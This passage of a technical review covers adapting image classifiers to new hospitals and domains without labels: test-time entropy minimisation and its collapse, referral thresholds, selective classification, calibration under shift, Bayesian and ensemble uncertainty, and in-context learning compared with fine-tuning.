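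The table gives results on two datasets, with standard deviations over repeated runs in brackets. In Camelyon17, the target is a new hospital. In FMoW, the task is to classify buildings and land use in satellite images taken after the training period. The FMoW score is the accuracy in the region of the world where accuracy is lowest. All but one of the methods used randomly altered images for training.

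| Method | Camelyon17, accuracy (%) | FMoW, worst-region accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, unaltered images | 70.8 (7.2) | 33.7 (1.5) |
| Standard training | 82.0 (7.4) | 34.8 (1.5) |
| CORAL | 77.9 (6.6) | 34.1 (0.6) |
| DANN | 68.4 (9.2) | 34.6 (1.7) |
| Pseudo-labelling | 67.7 (8.2) | 33.7 (0.2) |
| FixMatch | 71.0 (4.9) | 32.1 (2.0) |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 (1.7) | 37.8 (0.6) |
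| SwAV | 91.4 (2.0) | 36.3 (1.0) |
| Training with the true labels | not tested | 58.7 (1.4) |

On Camelyon17, SwAV was nearly as accurate at the new hospital as on held-out patches from the source hospitals, where it scored 92.3%. Its accuracy also varied much less from run to run than that of standard training, which varied by several points. This is the best evidence in the benchmark for adapting without labels. But standard training gained even more, 11.2 points, just from altering the images. The alterations included random colour changes, which imitate differences in staining, and required no data from the new hospital.

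DANN, CORAL, basic pseudo-labelling and FixMatch all did worse than standard training on both datasets. On Camelyon17, DANN did worse by an average of 13.6 points, though the exact gap is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. The same code, except for CORAL, beat standard training on a well-known shift from photographs to sketches, so faulty code is an unlikely explanation. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that FixMatch did worse than Noisy Student because it produces new pseudo-labels at every step from the start of training, when the network still makes many mistakes.

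On FMoW, the best method without target labels gained 3.0 points over standard training, while training with the true labels gained 23.9. To get the second figure, the researchers trained a network with the correct labels for the same images that the other methods had used unlabelled. This was full training on a very large number of labels, so the result shows how much information the labels contain, not how much fine-tuning on a few would help.

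Results on the other datasets gave little support for adapting without labels. On camera-trap photographs, no method improved on standard training, even with 819,120 unlabelled images, though those images came from cameras outside the target domain. The methods generally did worse than standard training at estimating wealth from satellite images, detecting heads of wheat and predicting how molecules behave, and about the same on text. The successful methods rely on altering an input without changing its label, and researchers know how to do this much better for photographs than for molecules or text.

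### Choosing the settings without labels

All these methods have settings, such as the strength of the alignment penalty and the number of training steps. Sagawa and colleagues chose these settings using labelled data from a separate validation domain, which for Camelyon17 was another hospital. An operator without such data has to choose them another way.

*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) tested 15 criteria for choosing an adaptation method's settings without target labels. Its main experiment covered six adaptation methods and 21 shifts between sets of images. A network without adaptation averaged 63.5%. The best method reached 72.4% when its settings were chosen using target labels, and 69.7% when they were chosen using the best label-free criterion, which measures how well the outputs form clusters. That criterion therefore achieved about 70%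 of the gain possible with target labels. Settings chosen using the worst criterion scored 24.7%.

Most settings did not help. Depending on the method, between 15% and 48% of the saved networks beat the unadapted one (25% for DANN). Ericsson and colleagues also report that many published studies chose their settings using the labels of the target test set. Such results overstate what an operator without labels can expect.

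The risk grows when the source data is no longer available during adaptation. In tests of this case on images of everyday objects, an unadapted network scored 56.5%. One method scored 62.7% with settings from the best criterion and 1.6% with settings from another. The unadapted network was among the candidates, but several criteria did not select it. Picking the network with the most confident predictions gave an accuracy of 4.8% for one method.

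Lalou and colleagues later extended this kind of test to 51 shifts, in text, tables and biomedical signals as well as images. They again found a clear gap between settings chosen with and without target labels. One criterion they tested, circular validation, adapts a classifier from source to target, uses its predictions as labels to adapt back, and checks whether the result recovers the true source labels. This requires the source data and roughly doubles the training.

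### Adapting while the classifier is in use

A hospital often receives a network without the slides that trained it, for reasons of privacy or cost. Test-time adaptation requires only the network and the patches that arrive. The method that most later work builds on comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. Their loss is the entropy of the network's predictive probabilities:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

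where p_c is the probability of class c. For two classes, using natural logarithms, H is 0.69 when the probabilities are 50% and 50%, 0.50 when they are 80% and 20%, and 0.20 when they are 95% and 5%. Lowering the entropy therefore makes predictions more confident.

Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer takes an internal signal x, subtracts its mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and then rescales the result:

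x′ = γ (x − μ)/σ + β

Tent discards the means and standard deviations from the source data and calculates new ones from each batch of incoming patches. After the network classifies a batch, Tent adjusts γ and β slightly to lower the average entropy, and the change takes effect from the next batch. γ and β make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues kept the rest fixed because those parameters hold everything the network has retained from its source training.

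Recomputing the means and standard deviations at the new hospital can alone remove the effect of a simple change in stain. Suppose a signal for darkness has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 at the source hospitals, and a stronger dye raises every value by 3. With the old statistics, an average patch at the new hospital has a normalised value of 1.5, as if it were unusually dark. The new statistics return that value to 0. But if the mean has risen because the batch contains more tumours, the same step removes real evidence of disease.

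This recalculation alone can bring most of the benefit. On small photographs with severe artificial corruptions, such as noise and blur, the original network's error was 67.2%. Recalculating the statistics reduced it to 42.6%, and the full method reduced it to 37.3%. On larger photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the error was 49.9% with recalculation alone and 44.0% with the full method.

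Tent also reduced the error of a network trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, from 18.2% to 10.0%. When the network was trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, which is harder, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Ericsson and colleagues found that Tent improved accuracy on corrupted photographs whichever criterion they used to choose its settings. But on the images of everyday objects, it lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 49.3% even with the best settings.

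### Why more confidence can mean more accuracy

Wang and colleagues started from the observation that, on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy are more often right. This suggests how making a network more confident could make it more accurate. On this account, the confident and mostly correct predictions determine the changes to γ and β, and the uncertain images benefit because all images share these parameters.

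In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation by adapting the network only on images it had initially misclassified. Its accuracy on a separate set of images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when they used all the images for adaptation, so correct predictions can't be the main source of the improvement.

An alternative explanation is that lowering the entropy gathers the images into tighter clusters in feature space. At first the clusters stay close to the features of the training images, so the network's existing class boundaries still fit and accuracy rises. After many more steps the clusters drift away from the training features and accuracy falls. The clusters became tighter in both phases in more than 98% of cases, so tightness alone does not show whether adaptation is helping.

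The two-class formula shows why the method cannot correct a confident error. Let z be the tumour logit minus the normal logit, and p the resulting probability of tumour. The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z p(1 − p). When tumour is the more likely answer, z is positive and the slope is negative, so minimising the entropy raises z further. When normal is more likely, minimising the entropy lowers z. In both cases, training moves the network further towards the answer it already favours, even if that answer is wrong.

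For the patches with dark nuclei, p is 0.95 and z is 2.94, so the slope of the entropy with respect to z is about −0.14 and each step raises the probability of tumour. With true labels, each step would lower it. Minimising the entropy of these patches therefore moves the shared parameters in the wrong direction, though other patches in the batch could still offset this.

### How adaptation collapses to one class

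The loss reaches a minimum when the network gives every patch the same answer with complete certainty. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) used pairs of hospitals from Camelyon17 to show how a network reaches this minimum. They trained a network on one hospital and adapted it to another, where about half of the patches were tumour.

In one pair, the network classified 62.8% of the new patches as normal before adaptation and 52.4% afterwards, close to the true share. In another, the share classified as normal rose from 85.0% to 100%. There, the change in stain had moved more than half of the tumour patches to the normal side of the boundary, where they mixed with the normal ones. Tent usually leaves the final classifier fixed, so it tightened this mixed cluster on the normal side. More tumour patches then crossed to that side, which made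 the next update even more one-sided.

Collapse also happened with photographs. Artificial fog made a network classify 25.5% of its images as geysers, although only 0.2% were. After adaptation, it classified 99.3% as geysers. Nielen and colleagues conclude that collapse begins with a bias caused by the shift, which lowering the entropy then amplifies.

On balanced patches, a collapsed tumour classifier is correct half the time but almost 100% confident, so anyone using its confidence to decide which patches to check would check none. A hospital can detect the collapse without labels by tracking the share of patches assigned to each class, though this will not reveal errors that leave the shares unchanged.

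Less dramatic failures are harder to notice. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted the same network to blurred photographs five times, changing only the random seed. They used DeYO, a later method that also checks whether predictions depend on the shapes in an image. The final entropy was almost the same each time, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6%. All five runs did better than the unadapted network, which scored 27.1%, but an operator could not have told from the loss which one to keep.

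### Remedies for collapse

One remedy is to leave out inputs the model is uncertain about. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, describes a method called EATA that adapts only on low-entropy predictions, because high-entropy ones can reduce accuracy. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a reason in *Adapt in the Wild*. Just before a network collapses, some inputs produce very large gradients, and hence large changes to the parameters. Filtering out high-entropy inputs removes some of these but leaves in confident errors. It also seems to discard useful data, since Press and colleagues found that even misclassified images can help.

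For the inputs that remain, Niu and colleagues use sharpness-aware minimisation. It looks for parameters at which the entropy stays low even after a small change in the worst direction, so that one bad update does little harm. Each update first moves the parameters a fixed distance in the direction that raises the entropy fastest. It then calculates the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original parameters.

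This method, SAR, also resets the network to its original parameters when a running average of the entropy falls below a threshold, because a collapsed network has an abnormally low entropy. Another method, RDumb, resets on a fixed schedule, every 1,000 steps. Resets limit how long a failure can last, but they discard what the network has learned about the new domain.

Niu and colleagues found that the type of normalisation layer also matters. Layers that calculate their statistics from a whole batch become unreliable when batches are small, mix several shifts or contain mostly one class. Layers that use each image's own statistics are more stable, though networks with these layers can still collapse. SAR², an extended version of SAR, keeps a running average of the features for each predicted class and penalises the network if the midpoint of these averages leans towards any one class. Niu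 and colleagues report a 21.9% gain in accuracy over SAR for one network when class frequencies changed over time.

Nielen and colleagues balance the predicted classes directly so that the larger one doesn't dominate the updates. With K classes, they multiply each input's entropy by 1 / (K × the current share of inputs with the same predicted class). If a network classifies 85% of patches as normal and 15% as tumour, each "normal" patch gets a weight of 0.59 and each "tumour" patch a weight of 3.33, so both groups count equally in the loss.

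They compared this method with others on every pair of Camelyon17 hospitals, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on tumour and normal patches.

| Method | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 87.4 |
| Tent | 87.9 |
| SAR | 87.4 |
| DeYO | 92.7 |
| ROID | 94.8 |
| Balancing the predicted classes | 96.5 |

ROID gives more weight to inputs whose predictions differ from the usual ones and keeps a running average of the adapted and original networks. Tent's accuracy varied widely around its average, falling to about 50%, no better than guessing, on a substantial fraction of the pairs. Balancing the classes prevented this drop on every pair.

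These are the strongest recent results for adapting without labels to a new hospital, but Camelyon17 suits the method because half its patches are tumour. At a hospital where one patch in ten is tumour, a network that classified every patch correctly would give each tumour patch nine times the weight of a normal one. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that uneven class frequencies can make the weights unreliable. The gains on other medical images were also smaller. Balanced accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62.7% on mammograms and from 42.9% to 44.0% on brain scans, where the original network was poor.

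To deal with the variation between runs, Shamsi and colleagues adapt several copies of the normalisation parameters and average their predictions. They also push the copies apart during adaptation so that they do not all make the same mistake. On corrupted photographs that arrived one at a time, one of their networks averaged 29.9% accuracy without adaptation, 60.6% with DeYO, 62.2% with a simple average of several copies, and 63.4% with the best version that also pushed the copies apart. Averaging made the result more reliable, but most of the improvement came from adapting at all.

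### The network's uncertainty as its own teacher

Entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling replace the missing labels with the network's predictive probabilities. Both methods change the weights, but they depend on the quality of the network's uncertainty as much as an operator who keeps the weights fixed and relies on that uncertainty. If the network stays confident when its accuracy falls, it trains on its own mistakes.

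In *Uncertainty-guided Source-free Domain Adaptation*, Roy, Trapp and colleagues (2022) tried to improve the uncertainty estimates before using them. They note that common types of network tend to be overconfident on inputs far from the training data, so their pseudo-labels can be confident but wrong. They started from SHOT, an existing method that treats all inputs equally. It lowers the entropy of each prediction while rewarding an even spread of predictions over the classes.

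Roy and colleagues instead weight each input by how much confidence the source data justify in the network's prediction. They replace the single set of final-layer weights with a bell-shaped distribution around it, known as a Laplace approximation. The distribution is wider for weights that the source data determined less precisely. Averaging the predictions over this distribution lowers the confidence on inputs unlike the source data, so these inputs count for less during adaptation. The calculation requires one pass through the source data, which whoever trained the network can do before sharing the network. In their tests, this method handled strong shifts better than SHOT.

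The weighting helps with patches that look unlike the source data, such as those with a new stain. It assumes something close to covariate shift, which Roy and colleagues state explicitly. Patches with dark nuclei resemble the source data but have a different correct label at the new hospital, so they would keep a high weight and continue to train the network toward the wrong answer.

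## The case for keeping the weights fixed and acting on uncertainty

Roy and colleagues used uncertainty to decide how much each patch should count when updating the network's weights. Advocates of fixed weights would instead skip the update, accept the network's confident answers, and send the rest to a pathologist.

Much of the case for fixed weights is about testing. If the developers have measured a network's errors on thousands of slides, those measurements apply to it until somebody changes its weights. A fine-tuned version may handle rare conditions worse, as Khan and colleagues' did with pneumonia, and test-time adaptation produces a new version after every batch. Somebody would have to test each new version, perhaps with very few labelled slides. Tests at the source hospitals show how the original network treats the kinds of patch tested there, though not how accurate it will be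 at the new hospital.

A fixed network also needs no data from the new domain, so it gives a usable probability for the first patch. Fine-tuning first needs labels, and Tent first needs a batch of patches.

The best recent example is Hetairos, a network that sorts H&E slides of brain and spinal cord tumours into 102 subtypes (Jin, Shmatko and colleagues, 2026, *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model*). The molecular test that normally determines the subtype costs about €400 and takes around two weeks, while Hetairos takes 12 minutes per scanned slide. Jin and colleagues trained it on slides from Heidelberg and called a prediction high-confidence if its probability was above 50%.

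| | Heidelberg | Outside hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all cases | 75% | 68% |
| Share of cases with high confidence | 70% | 55% |
| Accuracy on high-confidence cases | 88% | 87% |
| Accuracy on low-confidence cases | 46% | 45% |

Accuracy fell by seven points overall but barely changed within each group. If only the shares had changed and each group's accuracy had stayed at Heidelberg's level, overall accuracy would have been 0.55 × 0.88 + 0.45 × 0.46, or 69%. For an outside hospital that sent every low-confidence case for molecular testing, the shift would therefore have mostly meant more tests rather than more errors, though about one in eight of the answers it accepted would still have been wrong. Jin and colleagues still expect that retraining on slides from all the hospitals would improve accuracy at the outside ones.

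### When to answer and when to refer

The 50% threshold is only a convention, and a hospital can derive a better one from its costs. Let p be the network's confidence, C the cost of an error and r the cost of a review. If the confidence is calibrated, answering costs (1 − p) × C on average and referring costs r. The hospital should refer the case when

(1 − p) × C > r, or equivalently p < 1 − r/C

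If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, the threshold is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. At a confidence of 0.90, answering costs 10 on average, so a review is cheaper. At 0.98, answering costs 2, so the network should answer.

This is Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version for any number of classes, in which the cost of referral can vary from case to case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that an operator needs to know only which side of the threshold the true probability lies on, so 0.96 and 0.99 lead to the same decision if both are above it.

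The derivation assumes that the reviewer is always right. If pathologists mislabel 2% of the cases they receive, the expected cost of a review is 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 7, and the threshold falls to 0.93. Reviewers' errors matter far more for some tasks. Jin and colleagues gave 210 slides to five neuropathologists, who chose the right subtype 30% of the time on average from the H&E slide alone, compared with 68% for Hetairos. Referral makes sense there because the case gets a molecular test, not just a pathologist's review.

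Errors can also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a missed tumour carries a loss of 100, a false alarm 20 and a review 5, and let q be the probability of tumour. The expected loss is then 100q for the label "normal" and 20(1 − q) for the label "tumour". Both exceed 5 when q is between 0.05 and 0.75, so the hospital should refer those cases for review and accept the classifier's label for the rest.

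### What miscalibration costs

The rule treats p as the true chance that the answer is right. Suppose that at the new hospital, answers given at 0.97 are right only 80% of the time. The rule accepts them because the average cost calculated from p is 0.03 × 100 = 3, less than the review cost of 5. Their actual average cost is 0.20 × 100 = 20, four times the cost of a review.

If the network is underconfident, so that answers it gives at 0.90 are right 99% of the time, the hospital pays 5 for a review when answering would have cost 1 on average. With these costs, underconfidence can waste at most 5 per case, compared with up to 95 for overconfidence. A hospital that doubts the network's calibration therefore has good reason to set its threshold above 0.95.

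How far above depends on how wrong the probabilities are, which the hospital doesn't know. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) expresses the best possible referral rule as a function of the divergence between the estimated class probabilities and the true ones. Nobody can calculate that divergence without knowing the true probabilities.

Concept shift can make the errors especially costly. If a review cost 6 instead of 5, the threshold would be 0.94, and the hospital would accept the network's answers on the patches with dark nuclei, expecting each answer to cost 5. Only 20% of those answers are right, so each would cost 80 on average. As before, the hospital would need labels for some of these patches to discover this.

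### Coverage and selective risk

Costs are often hard to put into numbers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver. They describe a classifier that can abstain by two quantities that require no costs. **Coverage** is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and **selective risk** is the error rate among those answers:

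coverage = answers given / all inputs

selective risk = wrong answers given / answers given

The 200 patches from the earlier calibration example show how one trades off against the other.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Answers given | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100% | 47 | 23.5% |
| 67% | 160 | 80% | 33 | 20.6% |
| 83% | 100 | 50% | 15 | 15.0% |

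*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose the threshold. A hospital can set a maximum selective risk and have the classifier answer as many cases as possible without exceeding it. Or it can set a minimum coverage, perhaps because its pathologists have time to review only a fifth of the slides, and minimize the selective risk.

Geifman and El-Yaniv automated the first approach. Their method takes a trained network, a separate labelled sample and a target error rate. It sorts the sample by confidence and searches for the threshold that accepts the most examples while meeting the target. At each candidate threshold, it counts the accepted examples and the errors among them, then calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. For a single threshold, 688 accepted examples without an error would give 99.9% confidence that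 the error rate is at most 1%, because a classifier with a 1% error rate would get all 688 right with a probability of only about 0.001 (0.99 to the power of 688).

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it answered everything. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and was wrong on 4.86% of those.

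The guarantee holds only if the labelled sample and the later inputs come from the same distribution. The standard guarantee of conformal prediction, a related method that returns a set of possible classes, has the same requirement. A new hospital therefore can't rely on a 1% guarantee that the developers obtained with slides from the source hospitals.

### Better calibration does not mean better ranking

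Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare selective classifiers with the best possible one, which has a perfect ranking: every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The network in the table is right on 76.5% of patches, so with a perfect ranking it could answer that share without error. Its selective risk at 50% coverage would be zero instead of 15%. Rabanser and Papernot attribute such gaps to ambiguous labels, networks too simple for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift.

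Calibration does little to improve how the network ranks its answers by confidence. With two classes, temperature scaling raises or lowers every confidence without changing their order. Suppose the hospital finds that the network's answers at 0.97 are right only 80% of the time, and chooses a temperature of about 2.5 to turn 0.97 into 0.80. The referral rule now sends these patches for review, which saves an average of 15 on each. But with the threshold still at 0.95, the network will answer only if its original confidence was above 0.9994. The hospital avoids expensive errors by referring many more patches, and the network's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

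With more than two classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how examples rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot tested it on three kinds of network that sorted photographs into 100 classes. Calibration improved each time, but the gap from a perfect ranking hardly changed. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. The gap also grew under distribution shift, including at the new hospital in Camelyon17.

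### Averaging over many networks

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, explain that predictions from one fitted set of weights ignore epistemic uncertainty about those weights and so tend to be overconfident. The Bayesian remedy is to average over all plausible weights. If D is the labelled training data and θ a set of weights,

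p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The posterior p(θ | D) measures how plausible each set of weights is, given the training data. An ensemble replaces the integral over this posterior with a simple average of the predictions from a few networks that start from different random weights.

A toy model shows how averaging can raise uncertainty away from the training data. It is similar to one in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025). For some group of patches, let the tumour logit minus the normal logit be b + w × s, where s is the darkness of the stain. Every source slide has s = 1, so training determines only the sum b + w. Suppose the sum is 3. The table shows three of the many pairs of weights that fit the source data equally well, and the probability of tumour under each.

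| w | b | Source stain (s = 1) | Darker stain (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 6 | −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.95 | 0.67 |

A single network with w = 0 would remain 95% confident on the darker stain, but the average falls to 67%, so the hospital would refer the patch.

This works only if the networks disagree, and training an ensemble does not ensure that they will. When s is always 1, each training step changes b and w by the same amount, so networks that start with both near zero would end up with both near 1.5. On the darker stain, they would all give tumour a probability of about 99%, and their average would be more confident than it was at the source hospitals.

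An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computation and memory as a single network. Compressing the ensemble can make its probabilities less reliable. In Park and colleagues' tests on photographs in 100 classes, an ensemble had a calibration error (ECE) of 1.4%. When they trained a smaller network to imitate each member, the error rose to 12.9%, and their own compression method reduced this only to 9.5%.

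Monte Carlo dropout approximates Bayesian averaging with less computation. It runs one network many times on the same input, with a random selection of units switched off each time. In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) used it to distinguish two types of lung cancer. They ran each image tile 30 times, taking the average as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. Several earlier studies had picked their thresholds after seeing the validation data, which a new hospital could not do, so Dolezal and colleagues set theirs from the training data alone.

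On patients from an outside dataset, a standard network was right 85.3% of the time, while the dropout network's high-confidence answers were right 97.5% of the time. Dolezal and colleagues also tested the dropout network on 4,015 slides of tumours of neither type, for which any answer would be wrong. It marked 78.5% as low-confidence but gave high-confidence answers for the other 21.5%.

More elaborate measures of uncertainty do not always beat softmax confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared it with dropout and found almost no difference on two sets of small photographs. On the 60% of ImageNet images that each measure ranked as most certain, the error rate was about 10% with softmax confidence and more than 20% with dropout.

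### Why unlabelled slides leave the posterior unchanged

One might expect a Bayesian network to become more cautious after receiving thousands of oddly stained slides, but the standard model does not work this way. By Bayes' rule,

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × Π p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

The prior p(θ) is the plausibility of the weights before training. Each labelled patch multiplies it by the probability that θ gives to the patch's true label. If the label is unknown, the rule sums this probability over all possible labels. The sum is 1 for every θ, so an unlabelled patch doesn't change the plausibility of any set of weights. In the toy model, a million unlabelled slides with the darker stain would leave the three pairs of weights equally plausible. The pairs would still disagree about patches with this stain, so the confidence would stay at 67% from the first patch to the millionth.

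*A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) states that a model trained to predict labels from inputs can use unlabelled data only if its designers add assumptions about how the inputs relate to the labels. *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift* (2021) adds such an assumption by linking the distribution of inputs to the classifier's weights, so that unlabelled inputs from a new domain can change the posterior over those weights.

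Slavutsky and Blei instead make the prior over the weights θ depend on the inputs, including the new one. With two classes, their formula multiplies the prior plausibility of θ by p(1 − p) for every training input and for the new input, where p is the probability of tumour that θ gives for that input. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0475 when p is 0.95, so weights that make confident predictions become less plausible. The training labels offset this penalty on familiar patches by favouring weights whose predictions are confident and right, but may not offset it on an unfamiliar patch.

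In the toy model, the factor for a patch with the darker stain is about 0.045 when w is −6 or 0, but only 0.0001 when w is 6. The third pair of weights then contributes almost nothing to the average, so the new patch, even without a label, makes the classifier less certain, and the probability of tumour falls from 67% to 50%.

For real networks, Slavutsky and Blei train a second network that compares the new input with a summary of the training inputs and outputs a distribution over the final layer's weights. They have no data from the new domain, so they simulate shifts by drawing many small random samples of the training set, which differ by chance. They prove that with enough samples, at least one is likely to resemble the new domain, as long as the training set includes every kind of input found there. An unseen stain would violate this condition, although they also discuss an extension.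 The system stays fixed after training, so the same patch always produces the same distribution over the weights.

In a simulation where the training data had a gap in the middle of its range, their method was most uncertain inside the gap and had the lowest calibration error of the four methods they compared. It was also the most accurate in six tests on real photographs. The domain shift in the photograph tests was fairly mild, since a tenth of the training images already had the property that dominated the test images. Higher accuracy is also not direct evidence of better uncertainty estimates.

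### Changing the prompt instead of the weights

A newer way to adapt a classifier with fixed weights is to use a large language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word. An operator can use the model as a classifier by showing it a pathology report and comparing its probabilities for the words "malignant" and "benign". Adding a few labelled reports from the new hospital to the prompt changes these probabilities without changing the weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

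In-context learning can handle concept shift, which a fixed image classifier cannot. If the new hospital uses a phrase for benign findings that the old hospitals used for malignant ones, labelled examples in the prompt can show the model the new meaning. But the operator loses some of the advantages of fixed weights, because the method needs labels from the new domain and earlier tests of the model do not cover its behaviour with the new prompt.

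*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same data. It tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts that the model could not have seen before. One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a made-up film. For some of them, the training text always put the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning on the same data, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to choose names that had appeared as answers during training.

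The advantage of in-context learning was smaller on other tasks. It was still large when the model had to combine two statements into a conclusion, but almost disappeared for categories about which the data gave only one fact. Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by putting the data in the prompt, asking a model to write out what followed from it, and adding these inferences to the training set. Fine-tuning then did about as well as in-context learning, and sometimes better.

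*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for 18 open models. The researchers gave each model strings of symbols produced by an artificial grammar, then checked whether it assigned higher probabilities to new grammatical strings than to strings with one symbol added, removed or replaced. They measured this with the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. In-context learning also depended heavily on which symbols the grammar used, even when the rules stayed the same.

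When Ghosh and colleagues changed the grammar's rules between training and testing, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only on the grammar closest to the original. They attribute the conflicting results of earlier studies partly to unfair comparisons. Some gave the two methods different numbers of examples or models of different sizes, and one fine-tuned for only one pass through the data.

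Neither study tested classification at a new hospital, and both used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Ghosh and colleagues' first test is the closer parallel, because a hospital's labelled reports come from the same domain as the reports it wants to classify. In that test, fine-tuning usually performed better, and its lead grew with the number of examples. Fine-tuning requires a lot of computation during training, while in-context learning requires the model to process the examples whenever it classifies a new report.

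## Does a fixed classifier lose confidence when it loses accuracy?

Keeping the weights fixed and referring doubtful cases works only if the classifier becomes less confident where it becomes less accurate. Hetairos did this at outside hospitals, where it gave fewer high-confidence answers and those answers were about as accurate as before. But that is one network on one task, and tests of other networks have had mixed results.

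How far confidence needs to fall also depends on what the hospital uses the probabilities for. A cost calculation requires average confidence to fall as far as accuracy does, but sending the riskiest fifth of slides to a pathologist only requires confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Calibration on corrupted photographs

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison in 2019. They trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer networks on ImageNet, then tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. The resulting 80 corrupted versions of each test set are all examples of covariate shift.

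They compared the softmax confidence of a single network with six alternatives. Four were temperature scaling (with the temperature chosen on clean images), Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, and stochastic variational inference (SVI), a Bayesian method that learns a mean and a spread for each weight instead of a single value. The other two were versions of dropout and SVI that need less computation because they treat only the final layer as uncertain.

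The table gives the median and upper quartile of the calibration error (ECE) across the corrupted test sets, in percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| SVI | 6.4 | 18.7 | not tested | not tested |
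| Final-layer dropout | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Final-layer SVI | 13.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling worked well under mild corruption and poorly under strong corruption. A temperature chosen on clean images corrects for the network's overconfidence on those images, but the network becomes more overconfident as corruption increases. On a dataset of advertising clicks, where the researchers simulated shift by scrambling some of the input categories, temperature scaling made calibration worse, with a median calibration error of 11.3 points compared with 9.7 for the uncorrected network.

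Ensembles held up best, although their ECE on CIFAR-10 still exceeded 11 points on a quarter of the corrupted sets. Because a low ECE can mislead, Ovadia and colleagues also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true label. If a network gives tumour a probability of 80%, the score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 when the patch is tumour and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 when it is normal. The ensemble had the lowest median score on both sets of photographs (0.299 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.425 for a single network), so its probabilities were informative as well as better calibrated. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under strong corruption than the originals, which suggests that the benefit comes from averaging rather than size. An ensemble of five networks was enough to get most of that benefit.

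These tests all used inputs with a correct answer among the known classes. Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and tested them on Not-MNIST, which contains letters, so every answer was wrong. Most methods still answered with high confidence. SVI was the least confident on these images and performed best on rotated and shifted digits, but it was hard to train on larger datasets. In a test on DNA sequences, the researchers trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

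Newer corrections do better on corrupted images. *TrustMix* (2026) describes a method that, like temperature scaling, uses only clean images. Under the strongest corruption, the method had or tied for the lowest calibration error on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a 100-class set of photographs. Its results on log-likelihood, which also depends on how informative the probabilities are, were less consistent.

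### Why a more exact Bayesian network can do worse

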